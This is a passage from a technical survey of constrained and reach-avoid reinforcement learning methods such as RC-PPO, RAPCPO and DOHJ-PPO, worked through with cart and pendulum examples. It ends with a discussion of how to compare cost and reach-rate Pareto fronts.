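Sauté is a poor fit when every step has a cost, as in the pendulum task. Pan and colleagues found that it became overly conservative there and sometimes hardly ever reached the goal. The limit they gave it may be part of the reason. Suppose the lowest cost of a successful swing is 20 from half the starting states and 50 from the rest. A policy can then reach the goal every time and still meet an average limit of 35. But if each run has a budget of 35, no run from the harder states can succeed, and the reach rate cannot exceed one half.

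Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, soften the infinite penalty. They keep the accumulated cost in the state and subtract $\lambda$ times a run's total cost if that total exceeds the budget. An engineer cannot write such a penalty as an ordinary per-step reward, but she can once the state includes the accumulated cost. An infinite $\lambda$ gives Sauté's constraint on every run. To keep the probability of exceeding the budget $c_{\max}$ at or below $\alpha$, it is enough that

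$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\alpha\, c_{\max}},$$

where $\Psi^*$ is the best return without any constraint and $\bar\Psi$ the best return when every run must stay within budget. If these are 20 and 15, the budget is 50 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a penalty of 2 suffices. The resulting policy is safe enough but may be more cautious than necessary. With a slightly different penalty, Jiang and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for some risk level, but that level depends on $\lambda$. A user who wants exactly 5 per cent risk must therefore search over $\lambda$, and is back to tuning a coefficient.

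For a limit on expected cost, the accumulated cost is not enough information, because what one run may spend depends on what the others spend. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by having the policy choose budgets for the future. In a state with budget $b$, it picks an action and a budget $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, subject to

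$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

A cart with a budget of 20 could use 5 on a move that leads to a clear or a blocked aisle with equal probability, then limit its further cost to 0 in the clear aisle and 30 in the blocked one. This allows more cost where success requires more, as the separate limits for each starting state did earlier. Finding a policy that satisfies the constraints exactly can be NP-hard, but McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that loses no value if the cost may exceed the budget by a small $\epsilon$. The algorithm needs a finite, known model, so it is a planning result and not yet a replacement for PPO.

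### Prices that depend on unavoidable danger

RESPO, from *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), deals with states where even the safest policy may end in danger. It estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ of this for each state. With $V_r$ for the expected reward from a state and $V_c$ for the expected violation, the policy step maximises

$$(1-\phi(s))\,\big[V_r(s) - \lambda V_c(s)\big] - \phi(s)\,V_c(s).$$

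Where safety is possible, $\phi$ is 0 and the objective is the ordinary Lagrangian. Where danger is certain, $\phi$ is 1, so the reward disappears and the policy only tries to reduce the violation. In between, dividing by $1-\phi$ shows that the effective weight on a violation is $\lambda + \phi/(1-\phi)$, which is $\lambda + 1$ at $\phi = 0.5$ and $\lambda + 9$ at $\phi = 0.9$. This weight varies from state to state, unlike a coefficient in a sweep, which is the same in every state.

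*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the conditions for convergence to a locally optimal policy. The estimate of $\phi$ must be updated more slowly than the policy, and a finite $\lambda$ limits how closely the estimate describes the safest policy. In the reach-avoid task, the estimate covers danger but not whether the agent reaches the goal, so reaching the goal remains a reward and energy use still needs a cost limit.

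### Two algorithms called CPPO

The experiments of Pan and colleagues and those of So and colleagues both include a baseline called CPPO, but the two are different algorithms. For So and colleagues, it is the PID method that Stooke and colleagues named "constraint-controlled PPO", which limits the average cost. Pan and colleagues use "CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization", from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022). *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, averages only the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. The original algorithm applies it to runs with low reward, but Pan and colleagues describe their baseline as constraining the CVaR of cumulative cost.

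If nine runs in ten have a cost of 30 and the tenth has a cost of 80, the average cost is 35, but the CVaR for the worst tenth is 80. With a limit of 35, the policy satisfies the CPPO that constrains average cost but far exceeds the limit under the CPPO that constrains CVaR. Pan and colleagues found that the CPPO they tested was overly conservative, like Sauté. That finding is not evidence against the PID method in the earlier paper.

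## How reaching and safety are built into the value function

Lagrangian methods, CPO and Sauté all reward the agent for reaching the goal. Methods based on *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory, instead replace the sum of rewards with a learned number whose sign shows whether a run reaches the goal safely.

### A value whose sign means success

The engineer supplies two functions of the state. The function $g(x)$ is zero or negative in the goal set and positive outside it, and the function $h(x)$ is positive in the unsafe set and zero or negative elsewhere. Distances are a natural choice for both. The *reach-avoid value* of a policy from a starting state $x_0$ is

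$$V(x_0) = \min_{T}\ \max\Big\{ g(x_T),\ \max_{t \le T} h(x_t) \Big\}.$$

For each possible arrival time $T$, the outer maximum is the larger of the distance from the goal at that time and the worst safety violation up to then. The minimum over $T$ then gives the value for the best arrival time. $V$ is zero or negative exactly when the run enters the goal without touching the unsafe set on the way.

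Suppose a warehouse cart passes through four positions, with $g$ equal to 6, 4, 2 and $-3$, and $h$ equal to $-5$, $-1$, $-2$ and $-4$. At the last position, $g$ is $-3$ and the worst $h$ so far is $-1$, so the value of the run is the larger of the two, $-1$. If $h$ had been $+1$ at the second position because the cart brushed a worker, the value would be $+1$, and nothing the cart did later could lower it to zero. If rewards were summed instead, a large enough bonus could offset the collision.

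Reinforcement learning usually relies on a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the value of the next one. For an ordinary return, this is the present reward plus $\gamma$ times the next value. The reach-avoid value has its own version:

$$V(x_t) = \max\big\{h(x_t),\ \min\{g(x_t),\ V(x_{t+1})\}\big\}.$$

Working backwards through the cart's safe run gives $-3$, $-2$, $-1$ and $-1$, which agrees with the direct calculation.

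*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) adapts this equation for learning from trial runs. It explains why an engineer cannot solve the reaching and avoiding problems separately and then combine the answers. From some states, a robot can reach the goal or stay safe, but not both. From others, it cannot stay safe forever, but it can reach the goal before the danger arrives.

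They also argue that sums of rewards are only proxies for safe arrival. In their test, a simulated particle had to reach a box without hitting obstacles. Training on summed costs worked reasonably well only with a suitable collision penalty, and even then the particle often passed close to the obstacles. When they added two thin obstacles, the summed version failed in the region behind the new obstacles. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the summed version used a discount factor of 0.95 and the reach-avoid version used 0.9999. At 0.95, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 8 per cent of its value.

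A sum of rewards can express safe arrival exactly. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves that, for a fixed time horizon, the reach-avoid probability equals an ordinary value function with an additive reward. The simplest such reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, in a run that ends when it first touches the goal or the unsafe set. A controller that has never arrived learns nothing from this reward, whereas the max-min value measures how near each run came to success.

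### Why the equation needs a discount

The plain reach-avoid equation can have false solutions. Suppose a policy leaves the cart parked six metres from the dock, where $g = 6$ and $h = -5$. The cart's state never changes, so the equation becomes $V = \max\{-5, \min\{6, V\}\}$, and every number from $-5$ to $6$ satisfies it. The true value is $6$, but a learner that started with an estimate of $-2$ would keep it and wrongly classify the parked cart as successful.

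Learning algorithms therefore need an update that is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by at least a fixed factor. Such an update has only one solution, and repeating it leads there from any starting guess. Hsu and colleagues obtain a contraction with

$$V(x_t) = (1-\gamma)\max\{g(x_t), h(x_t)\} + \gamma \max\big\{h(x_t),\ \min\{g(x_t), V(x_{t+1})\}\big\}.$$

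With this equation, the parked cart's only possible value is 6. The discount factor $\gamma$ acts like the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode stops at once and the cart's current position determines the outcome.

Since the run might stop before the cart arrives, the discounted value is pessimistic. Hsu and colleagues prove that every state it classifies as safe and able to reach the goal really is. The set of states it accepts grows with $\gamma$ and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

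This guarantee holds for the exact solution but not for a neural network's estimate. Hsu and colleagues measured a false-success rate of 20 per cent in a simulated lunar landing. A false success is a state with a favourable estimate from which the learned policy fails. Hsu and colleagues recommend simulating the policy from the state and trusting the outcome over the estimate. With an accurate simulator, this removes all false successes.

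El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the pessimism by discounting the margin itself. They use the smallest value of $e^{-\lambda s} g$ over time, where $s$ is the time elapsed and $\lambda$ the discount rate. The discount factor is positive, so the value keeps the correct sign, and they prove that the matching update is a contraction. Their result covers reaching a goal or avoiding a danger, but not both. Late arrivals also become hard to tell from failures. With a discount equivalent to 0.99 per step, entering a goal at step 200 with $g=-3$ has a value of $-0.4$, while never arriving has a value of 0 if there is no time limit.

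### RC-PPO: a violation flag and a budget

A reach-avoid value contains no cumulative cost, so a wasteful route is as good as a frugal one. RC-PPO brings cost in by adding two variables to the state. The flag $y$ is $-1$ until the run enters the unsafe set and $+1$ from then on. The remaining budget $z$ starts at a chosen $z_0$ and falls by the cost of each step. So and colleagues then define a new goal function:

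$$\hat g(x,y,z) = \max\{g(x),\ Cy,\ -z\},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant, in practice the largest value of $g$. This maximum is zero or negative only if all three terms are. The robot must be in the goal set, must never have been unsafe, and must have spent no more than $z_0$. Reaching the new goal is therefore equivalent to arriving safely within budget.

The flag records past violations, so the equation no longer needs $h$. The value of a run is simply the lowest $\hat g$ along it, and its Bellman equation, with $\hat x = (x,y,z)$, is

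$$\hat V(\hat x_t) = \min\{\hat g(\hat x_t),\ \hat V(\hat x_{t+1})\}.$$

The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem becomes a search for the smallest $z_0$ at which some policy has $\hat V \le 0$. The paper by So and colleagues relates this to the *epigraph form* from optimisation, where minimising a quantity is equivalent to minimising an upper bound on it.

The cart's run shows how this works. Suppose that its three moves cost 5, 3 and 4, that it stays safe, and that $C=6$. With two different starting budgets, the numbers are:

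| Step | $g$ | $z$, budget 15 | $\hat g$, budget 15 | $z$, budget 10 | $\hat g$, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

With a budget of 15, the lowest $\hat g$ is $-3$, so the run succeeds. With a budget of 10, the lowest $\hat g$ is 2, because the cart is 2 over budget when it reaches the dock. The smallest budget that gives a value of zero or less is 12, the cost of the route. If another safe route cost 9, the smallest workable budget over all policies would be 9 or lower.

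RC-PPO does not use a coefficient to weigh energy use against reaching the goal. All goal states satisfy the same condition, so it has none of the unequal bonuses that made the weighted reward favour the wrong policy in So and colleagues' two-state example. Sauté trains for a single budget fixed by the user, while RC-PPO searches for the smallest budget that works from each starting state.

The budget construction does not depend on the max-min value. An engineer could add the same flag and budget to the state in ordinary PPO and give a reward of 1 for arriving with $y=-1$ and $z \ge 0$. Under deterministic dynamics, a positive return would then also mean safe arrival within budget, though the reward would be sparse. A comparison between RC-PPO and PPO on the original state therefore tests two changes at once, the budget in the state and the max-min value.

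### Training for every budget, then choosing one

In phase one, RC-PPO trains a single policy for a range of budgets. At the start of each run, it draws $z_0$ uniformly at random between user-set limits $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$. The policy network receives the remaining budget as an input, so it can act differently when little is left. Updates follow PPO's clipped rule, with the signs reversed because lower values are better and with advantages computed from $\hat V$.

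So and colleagues derive a formula for the direction in which to change the policy, but it applies to a modified process that stops once the run can no longer improve on its best $\hat g$. Since that process is hard to simulate during training, they use the states the policy actually visits instead. They also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a simplified version of phase one converges to a locally optimal policy.

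The trained network gives different policies for different budgets $z_0$, somewhat like a sweep. On the pendulum, So and colleagues found that a small $z_0$ produces a policy that saves energy but fails to reach the top, while a large $z_0$ produces a fast swing that uses more energy.

Phase two chooses among these behaviours. The policy from phase one samples its actions, so its value averages over several possible runs. RC-PPO replaces it with a deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action, and refits the value function to that policy. It then finds the smallest budget with $\hat V \le 0$ by bisection, testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half where $\hat V$ changes sign. Ten tests narrow an interval from 0 to 100 down to a width of about 0.1.

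Bisection works because if success is possible with one budget, it is also possible with any larger one. The exact optimal value has this property, but a neural network's approximation of it may not. The robot can repeat the search at every state it visits, or the engineer can train another network in advance to predict the result. Either way, the choice of budget depends on the sign of a learned value, and the false successes measured by Hsu and colleagues show that this sign can be wrong.

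### How discounting affects the budget

Like the plain reach-avoid equation, the update for $\hat V$ is not a contraction, and So and colleagues found that this harms performance. They apply the same remedy as Hsu and colleagues:

$$\hat V(\hat x_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\hat g(\hat x_t) + \gamma \min\{\hat g(\hat x_t),\ \hat V(\hat x_{t+1})\}.$$

For the cart with a budget of 12, this gives a starting value of about 0.12 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the search rejects this budget even though it is sufficient. It accepts budgets of about 12.12 or more. Discounting therefore acts as a small penalty on the time the cart spends away from the goal.

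Discounting adds more to the required budget on longer routes. In the earlier example of two pendulum swings, the slow swing has a cost of 35 over 100 steps and the fast one has a cost of 98 over 50. If $\hat g$ stays at 100 until arrival, then with exact discounted values at $\gamma=0.99$ the slow swing needs a budget of 208 and the fast one needs 163. The search would select the fast swing because it needs the smaller budget, although its cost is almost three times as high. With $\gamma=0.999$, the budgets are 46 and 103, and the search selects the slow swing. Dividing $g$ by ten has a similar effect, with budgets of 52 and 105 at $\gamma=0.99$.

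RC-PPO learned the low-energy swing in the experiments despite discounting. But the example shows that the scale of $g$ can affect the result, even though only its sign matters in the undiscounted theory.

So and colleagues prove that discounting does no harm if successful states lie far enough below zero. Suppose that $\hat g$ is below $-\epsilon$ whenever it is negative, that its largest value is $G_{\max}$, and that an episode lasts at most $T_{\max}$ steps. Every successful run then has a negative value if

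$$\frac{\gamma^{T_{\max}}}{1-\gamma^{T_{\max}}} > \frac{G_{\max}}{\epsilon}.$$

To create such a gap, the paper sets $g=-300$ at every goal state. But this does not create a gap in $\hat g$, because a run that arrives with 1 unit of budget left has $\hat g = -1$, however low $g$ is. The search looks for runs like this, which nearly exhaust their budgets. Even if $\hat g$ had a gap of 300, the condition would cover pendulum episodes of at most 26 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, since $g$ is about 987 when the rod hangs straight down. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so longer episodes may still work, though without the theorem's guarantee.

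### Failures and random dynamics

RC-PPO can assign the same value to a safe failure and an unsafe one. Suppose the cart moves from $g=6$ to $g=4$ and then hits a worker. The flag changes to $+1$ and $\hat g$ rises to 6, but the value of the run is the lowest $\hat g$ so far, which is still 4. A cart that stops safely at $g=4$ has the same value. Raising $C$ does not help, because the minimum already includes the moment before the collision. If no route from the starting state reaches the goal within the cost limit, the undiscounted objective may therefore not favour safe behaviour over unsafe behaviour. So and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

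They also acknowledge that their theory assumes deterministic dynamics, which excludes domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator's physics during training so that the policy will work on a real robot. When the physics varies, the value becomes an average over runs, and the sign of an average doesn't show how often a run succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, each with a value of $-3$. If the failed runs each have a value of 40, the average is $+1.3$ and the policy appears to fail. If they each have a value of 20, the average is $-0.7$ and the same policy appears to succeed.

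### RAPCPO: a value that bounds a probability

RAPCPO deals with random dynamics by giving the size of the value a meaning as well as its sign. Pan and colleagues choose a positive constant $M$ and set $g=-M$ in the goal set and $g>0$ outside it. They set $h=M$ in the unsafe set and $h=-M$ elsewhere. Their value function is the solution of

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\ \min\big\{g(x),\ \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(x')]\big\}\Big\},$$

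where $x'$ is the random next state. The maximum and minimum clamp the value, so that it is $-M$ at the goal and $M$ in the unsafe set. Elsewhere it is the discounted average of the next values, or $g(x)$ if that is lower. The factor $\gamma$ makes the update a contraction.

Pan and colleagues prove that whenever $V(x)$ is negative, the reach-avoid probability is at least $-V(x)/M$. They call a function with this kind of guarantee a *reach-avoid probability certificate*. Suppose that $M=100$ and $\gamma=0.999$, and that the cart's next move reaches the dock with probability 0.9 and hits a worker with probability 0.1. The value is

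$$0.999\,(0.9 \times (-100) + 0.1 \times 100) = -79.9,$$

so the certified probability is 0.799. The bound is correct but loose, because each unsafe run cancels a successful one. If the cart instead stopped safely forever in the other 10 per cent of cases, those runs would have a value of 0 and the bound would be 0.899. Unlike RC-PPO's value, this one distinguishes between a collision and a safe failure.

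A simpler equation, taken by Pan and colleagues from earlier work, assigns 1 to the goal, 0 to the unsafe set, and $\gamma$ times the expected next value to every other state. This is the ordinary discounted return for a reward of 1 on arrival. It gives a tighter bound, 0.899 in both versions of the example, but the learner gets no information until it reaches the goal. With the same amount of training, the clamped equation raised reach rates on four tasks from below half to above three-quarters.

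Pan and colleagues attribute this gain to the denser signal from $g$. In the exact solution, though, $g$ only caps the value when unsafe outcomes are likely. A policy that always stays safe but never reaches the goal has a value of 0, whatever positive numbers $g$ takes outside the goal. The gain must therefore come from the penalty for unsafe states or from $g$'s effect on estimates that have not yet converged.

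### Correcting for discounting

The shrinkage from discounting described earlier also weakens this certificate. At $\gamma=0.999$, the setting that Pan and colleagues use for RAPCPO, a policy certain to arrive at step 200 has a certified probability of 0.819. They correct for this with a *compensation factor*, which is the average discount among successful runs from a state:

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb E\big[\gamma^T \mid \text{the run reaches the goal safely}\big], \qquad \hat p(x) = -\frac{V(x)}{M\,\phi(x)}.$$

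In this example $\phi$ is also 0.819, so the corrected estimate $\hat p$ is 1. RAPCPO trains a separate network to predict $\phi$, using only successful runs. For a run that arrives at time $T$, the network's target for the state visited at step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}$.

Pan and colleagues treat $\hat p$ as an estimate and no longer as a certified bound. The guarantee is lost because $V$ and $\phi$ both come from neural networks. If the network's $\phi$ is a fifth too low, for instance, $\hat p$ is a quarter too high, and a true probability of 0.8 can appear as 1. If $V$ and $\phi$ were exact, $\hat p$ would still never exceed the true probability, because $\phi$ times the true probability is the discounted probability of success, which solves the simpler equation above, and $-V/M$ can never exceed that solution.

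On FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the compensation factor brought the estimates from the simpler equation much closer to the true probabilities. Pan and colleagues found that RAPCPO without the factor was too conservative to reach low costs on the control tasks.

### Arrival first, then cost

RAPCPO uses $\hat p$ to determine what to improve in each state. A state counts as feasible if $\hat p(x)$ is at least the required probability $p$. Training tries to make safe arrival more likely in every state, but tries to reduce cost only in feasible ones. Feasibility depends on what the current policy achieves, because what the best policy could achieve is unknown. Early in training, few states may be feasible, so the cart first learns to reach the dock and then to save energy.

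In feasible states, a policy change that helps one aim may hurt the other. RAPCPO estimates a separate gradient for each aim, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves that aim fastest. If the gradients conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other and adds the results. For example, with two parameters, if the arrival gradient is $(1,0)$ and the cost gradient is $(-1,1)$, removing the opposing parts leaves $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. Their sum, $(0.5,1.5)$, improves both aims for a small enough step.

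This projection affects where training stops. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, both projections are zero and the feasible states contribute nothing to the update. That can happen at a reach-avoid probability of 0.7 or 0.95, even when the user asked for 0.5. As long as a state remains feasible, the algorithm does not reduce excess reliability to save more energy. Pan and colleagues observe that the final probability is typically above $p$ and attribute this to the projection.

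In RAPCPO, $p$ therefore determines when cost begins to matter, and the final policy may not be the lowest-cost one that meets the threshold. Pan and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy for their surrogate objective, in problems with finitely many states and actions.

### Staying safe after arrival

A reach-avoid value takes no account of what happens after arrival. An aircraft may enter its target airspace safely but too fast to avoid hitting the ground afterwards. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, address this as the *reach-always-avoid* problem. In their notation, $r(s)$ is positive at the goal, $q(s)$ is positive in safe states, and the aim is to maximise

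$$\min\Big\{\max_t r(s_t),\ \min_t q(s_t)\Big\}.$$

The value is positive only if the agent reaches the goal at some point and never enters danger, before or after.

The problem provably reduces to two simpler ones. The agent first learns $V_A(s)$, the best safety margin it can maintain forever from each state. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which $\min\{r(s), V_A(s)\}$ replaces the goal function. Suppose one point in the target airspace has $r=5$ but $V_A=-2$, because a crash is unavoidable from there, while another has $r=3$ and $V_A=1$. The new goal function is $-2$ at the first point and $1$ at the second, so only the second counts as a successful arrival.

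A similar method handles the *reach-reach* problem, where the agent must visit two goals in either order. Reaching one goal counts only if the agent can still reach the other from there. In both problems, the best action may depend on the past. For example, which way a robot should turn at a crossroads may depend on which goal it has already visited. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add to the state the best reward and the worst safety margin so far or, when there are two goals, the best value so far of each reward. They prove that no further information about the past would help. Their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, learns the simpler values alongside the combined one.

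These value functions do not need a Lagrange multiplier to balance reaching against safety. But their theory assumes deterministic dynamics, and they do not solve the minimum-cost problem by themselves because they leave out cumulative cost. To find the lowest-cost route that also keeps the system safe after arrival, an engineer could try combining this goal function with RC-PPO's budget.

### What the user still has to choose

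RC-PPO requires a range of budgets. The range must include the unknown lowest cost, but a very wide one wastes training. So et al. suggest using the highest possible discounted cost as the upper limit, which is about 690 for a 200-step pendulum episode. If the range starts near zero, only about one run in seven gets a budget below 100, where the low-cost swings are found. The user also chooses $g$ (including its value at the goal), $C$ and $\gamma$. With exact undiscounted values, any valid choice of $g$ and $C$ leads to the same smallest budget, whereas changing a reward coefficient changes the problem.

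RAPCPO takes a required probability $p$, which an operator can interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. However, $p$ does not translate directly into a reach rate. In a noisy hopping task, Pan and colleagues found that $p=0$ produced a robot that hardly moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high reach rates at moderate cost, and values of 0.8 and above greatly increased the cost but added little reliability. Their main experiments use 0.5. An operator who wants 95 per cent reliability may therefore get a better controller by trying several lower values of $p$ and measuring the reach rate for each. DOHJ-PPO requires margin functions that mark the goals and dangers, and the scale of these functions can still affect learning once the algorithm adds a discount.

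## How cost and reach-rate fronts are compared

An engineer who tries several reward coefficients, cost limits or values of $p$ gets a set of trained networks. To compare two methods, she has to turn each method's set into a front, and some of her choices in doing so can determine which method wins.

### Staircase or hull

An evaluator first runs every policy on new test episodes to measure its average cost and reach rate, then deletes each policy that another one dominates. The sweep in the example with unequal goal rewards gave three policies, with (cost, reach rate) pairs of (25, 1), (10, 0.5) and (5, 0.5). The evaluator deletes the policy at cost 10 because the one at cost 5 has the same reach rate.

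She can join the two remaining points in two ways. A *staircase* shows, at each cost, the highest reach rate of any policy with that cost or less. It stays at 0.5 from cost 5 until cost 25, where it jumps to 1. A *convex hull* joins the points with a straight line, which passes through 0.75 at cost 15. A mixture of the two policies can achieve any point on that line.

Suppose a rival method produces a policy at (15, 0.7). It is above the staircase, so it offers a trade-off that no single swept policy matches. But it is below the hull, so a mixture of the two swept policies beats it. The rival's policy is therefore useful only if the user won't accept mixtures. Roijers and colleagues derive the set of policies worth keeping from what the user will accept, rather than assuming it is always the Pareto front. If the user accepts mixtures, the deterministic policies at the corners of the hull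 are enough, even if the user's preferences don't follow a weighted sum. Otherwise, every non-dominated policy has to be kept.

### Reducing a front to one number

The most common summary of a front is its *hypervolume*, which for two scores is an area. The experimenter picks a reference point that is worse than any policy of interest, say cost 30 and reach rate 0. Each policy covers the rectangle between its point and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. The policy at (5, 0.5) covers $25 \times 0.5 = 12.5$. The policy at (25, 1) covers 5, but half of that lies inside the first rectangle, so the total is 15. Adding the policy the sweep missed, at (20, 1), raises the total to 17.5.

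The same calculation under the hull gives different gains:

| Policies | Area under staircase | Area under hull |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep alone | 15 | 20 |
| Sweep and (20, 1) | 17.5 | 21.25 |
| Sweep and (15, 0.7) | 17 | 20 |

The policy at (15, 0.7) looks almost as valuable as the one at (20, 1) on the staircase, but it has no value under the hull.

*LEMUR* (2026) attributes the popularity of hypervolume to a property that other common measures lack: a set of policies that dominates another always has the larger value. But a set can have the larger hypervolume without dominating the other. The sweep has a hypervolume of 15, compared with 10 for the policy at (20, 1) alone, even though that policy dominates the sweep's only reliable policy. A method that returns a single policy will usually have a smaller hypervolume than one that returns many, so it is fairer to measure how much hypervolume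 the single policy adds to the other front.

The reference point also matters, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. With a reference cost of 30, a policy with cost 5 and reach rate 0.5 has a hypervolume of 12.5, and a policy with cost 25 and reach rate 1 has a hypervolume of 5. With a reference cost of 100, the values are 47.5 and 75. The ranking reverses at a reference cost of 45. An experimenter who chooses the reference point after seeing the results can therefore choose which policy ranks higher.

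*Expected utility*, which *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports beside hypervolume, needs no reference point. It is the average weighted score over a range of possible weights, using the policy meant for each weight. If the user instead picks the best available policy at each weight, a policy below the hull adds nothing, because it is never the best. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of safe-learning tasks from operations research, uses a related procedure that removes dominated algorithms and then favours those with the best weighted score over the largest range of weights. An algorithm that is good at finding non-dominated policies below the hull would do badly under that rule, even if users wanted those policies.

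*General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) defines the *epsilon indicator*, for scores where lower is better, as the smallest factor by which a set is worse than a reference set. Applying it here means replacing the reach rate with the failure rate and taking (5, 0.5) and (20, 1) as the reference set. The sweep matches the policy at cost 5 exactly. Its nearest substitute for the policy at cost 20 has cost 25 and also never fails, so the indicator is $25/20 = 1.25$, meaning that reliable arrival has a 25% higher cost with the sweep. But if the sweep's policy failed once in a thousand runs, the indicator would be infinite, since the reference policy never fails. Experimenters would then have to use differences instead of ratios. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) adds that the indicator is less sensitive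 than hypervolume, because its value depends on one policy and one score.

### Fronts from repeated sweeps

Changing the random seed changes the initial network and the random draws in training, so each repeat of a sweep gives a different front. Suppose the lowest cost at a reach rate of 1 is 22, 25, 28, 31 and 40 in five repeats. Pooling all the policies gives a front with a reach rate of 1 at cost 22, which only one of the five repeats achieved. A rival policy with a reach rate of 1 at cost 24 is worse than the pooled front but better than four of the five separate fronts at that reach rate.

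*Attainment surfaces* show this variation. For each point on the plot, the experimenter calculates the share of repeats that found a policy at least as good on both scores. The 50 per cent surface is the boundary of the region that at least half of the repeats attained, and in the example it meets a reach rate of 1 at cost 28. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) compares this surface to a median and notes that variability can differ across the plot. For example, a sweep may find the idle pendulum policy every time but the frugal swing only occasionally.

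The pooled front can be used to show that some coefficient can produce a certain trade-off, since one trained network that achieves it is enough, however many other runs failed. The median surface is a better guide to what an engineer can expect from running the sweep once.

### What it means to beat a sweep

If training with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on cost actually finds the policy with the highest value of $P - \lambda C$, no other policy can dominate it. A dominating policy would have a lower cost without a lower reach rate, or a higher reach rate without a higher cost, and so a higher weighted score. Luo and Pappas use the same argument for any scoring rule that always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same. The argument applies to each run in the sweep separately, and it doesn't require a convex attainable set or a fine grid of weights.

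If the measurements are accurate, a policy that dominates a swept policy therefore shows that training fell short of the optimum or that the training reward differed from the reported scores. A policy that falls in a gap between swept points is weaker evidence, because a weight that the grid skipped might have produced it. For the sweep that returned (5, 0.5) and (25, 1), the possibilities are:

| Position of the new policy | Example | Possible explanations |
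|---|---|---|
| Dominates a swept policy | (20, 1) | Imperfect training or a different objective |
| In a gap, above the hull | (20, 0.95) | Either of these, or a coarse grid |
| In a gap, below the hull | (15, 0.7) | The sweep may have lacked only random mixing |
| Dominated by a swept policy | (27, 0.9) | The sweep did better |

When a new policy dominates a swept policy on the plot, evaluating both on the swept policy's training reward can help to tell imperfect training from a different objective. If the new policy has the higher training return, the optimiser missed a better solution to its own problem. If it has the lower return, the objectives must differ, although training may also have been imperfect. In the example with unequal goal rewards and a cost weight of 0.5, the swept policy has a training return of $20 - 0.5 \times 25 = 7.5$, while the policy that dominates it has only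 $15 - 0.5 \times 20 = 5$, so the swept policy is dominated because of its reward rather than a failure of the optimiser.

A sweep can also reveal training failures without a comparison to another method. With exact optimisation, raising the weight on cost can never raise the cost of the best policy, as long as the reward counts cost in the same way as the plot and the other coefficients stay fixed. If a policy trained at $\beta = 1$ uses more energy than one trained at $\beta = 0.1$, training may therefore have failed. de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a similar check for single networks that take the reward weights as an input, based on the rank correlation between each weight and the corresponding return. They argue that a network can ignore these weights and still score well on standard measures such as hypervolume.

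### What a failed run costs

As in the planning examples, a policy that gives up early can have a low average cost if the experimenter averages over all test runs. Averaging over only the successful runs creates a different bias, because a policy may succeed only on the easy runs.

Suppose the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal is 20 from 95 per cent of starting states and 400 from the rest. A policy that always reaches the goal at the lowest cost has an average cost of 39. A second policy does the same from the easy starts but switches off immediately in the hard ones. Its reach rate is 0.95, and its average cost is 19 over all runs and 20 over successful runs. Someone who regards the two reach rates as comparable would conclude that the second policy halves the cost, although it is no more efficient from any start where it reaches the goal. Both policies average 20 when they are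 compared only on starts from which both succeed.

A policy that fails can instead have a high cost if the run continues. For example, a pendulum policy that applies full torque for all 200 steps without reaching the top has a cost of 1,600.

Some experimenters include failure in the score. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a safety violation as zero. This penalises failure when returns are positive, but under the same rule for energy costs, a crashed run would count as using no energy. An experimenter would have to assign each failed run a high cost instead, and so would again be choosing a penalty for failure. A simpler way is to compare costs only between policies that almost always reach the goal, as So and colleagues do when they test how noise in the controls affects energy use.

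### Averages and sampled actions

So and colleagues plot cost as an *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this is meant to reduce the influence of outlying runs. But the theorems about weighted rewards concern ordinary expectations, and PPO is designed to maximise an expectation.

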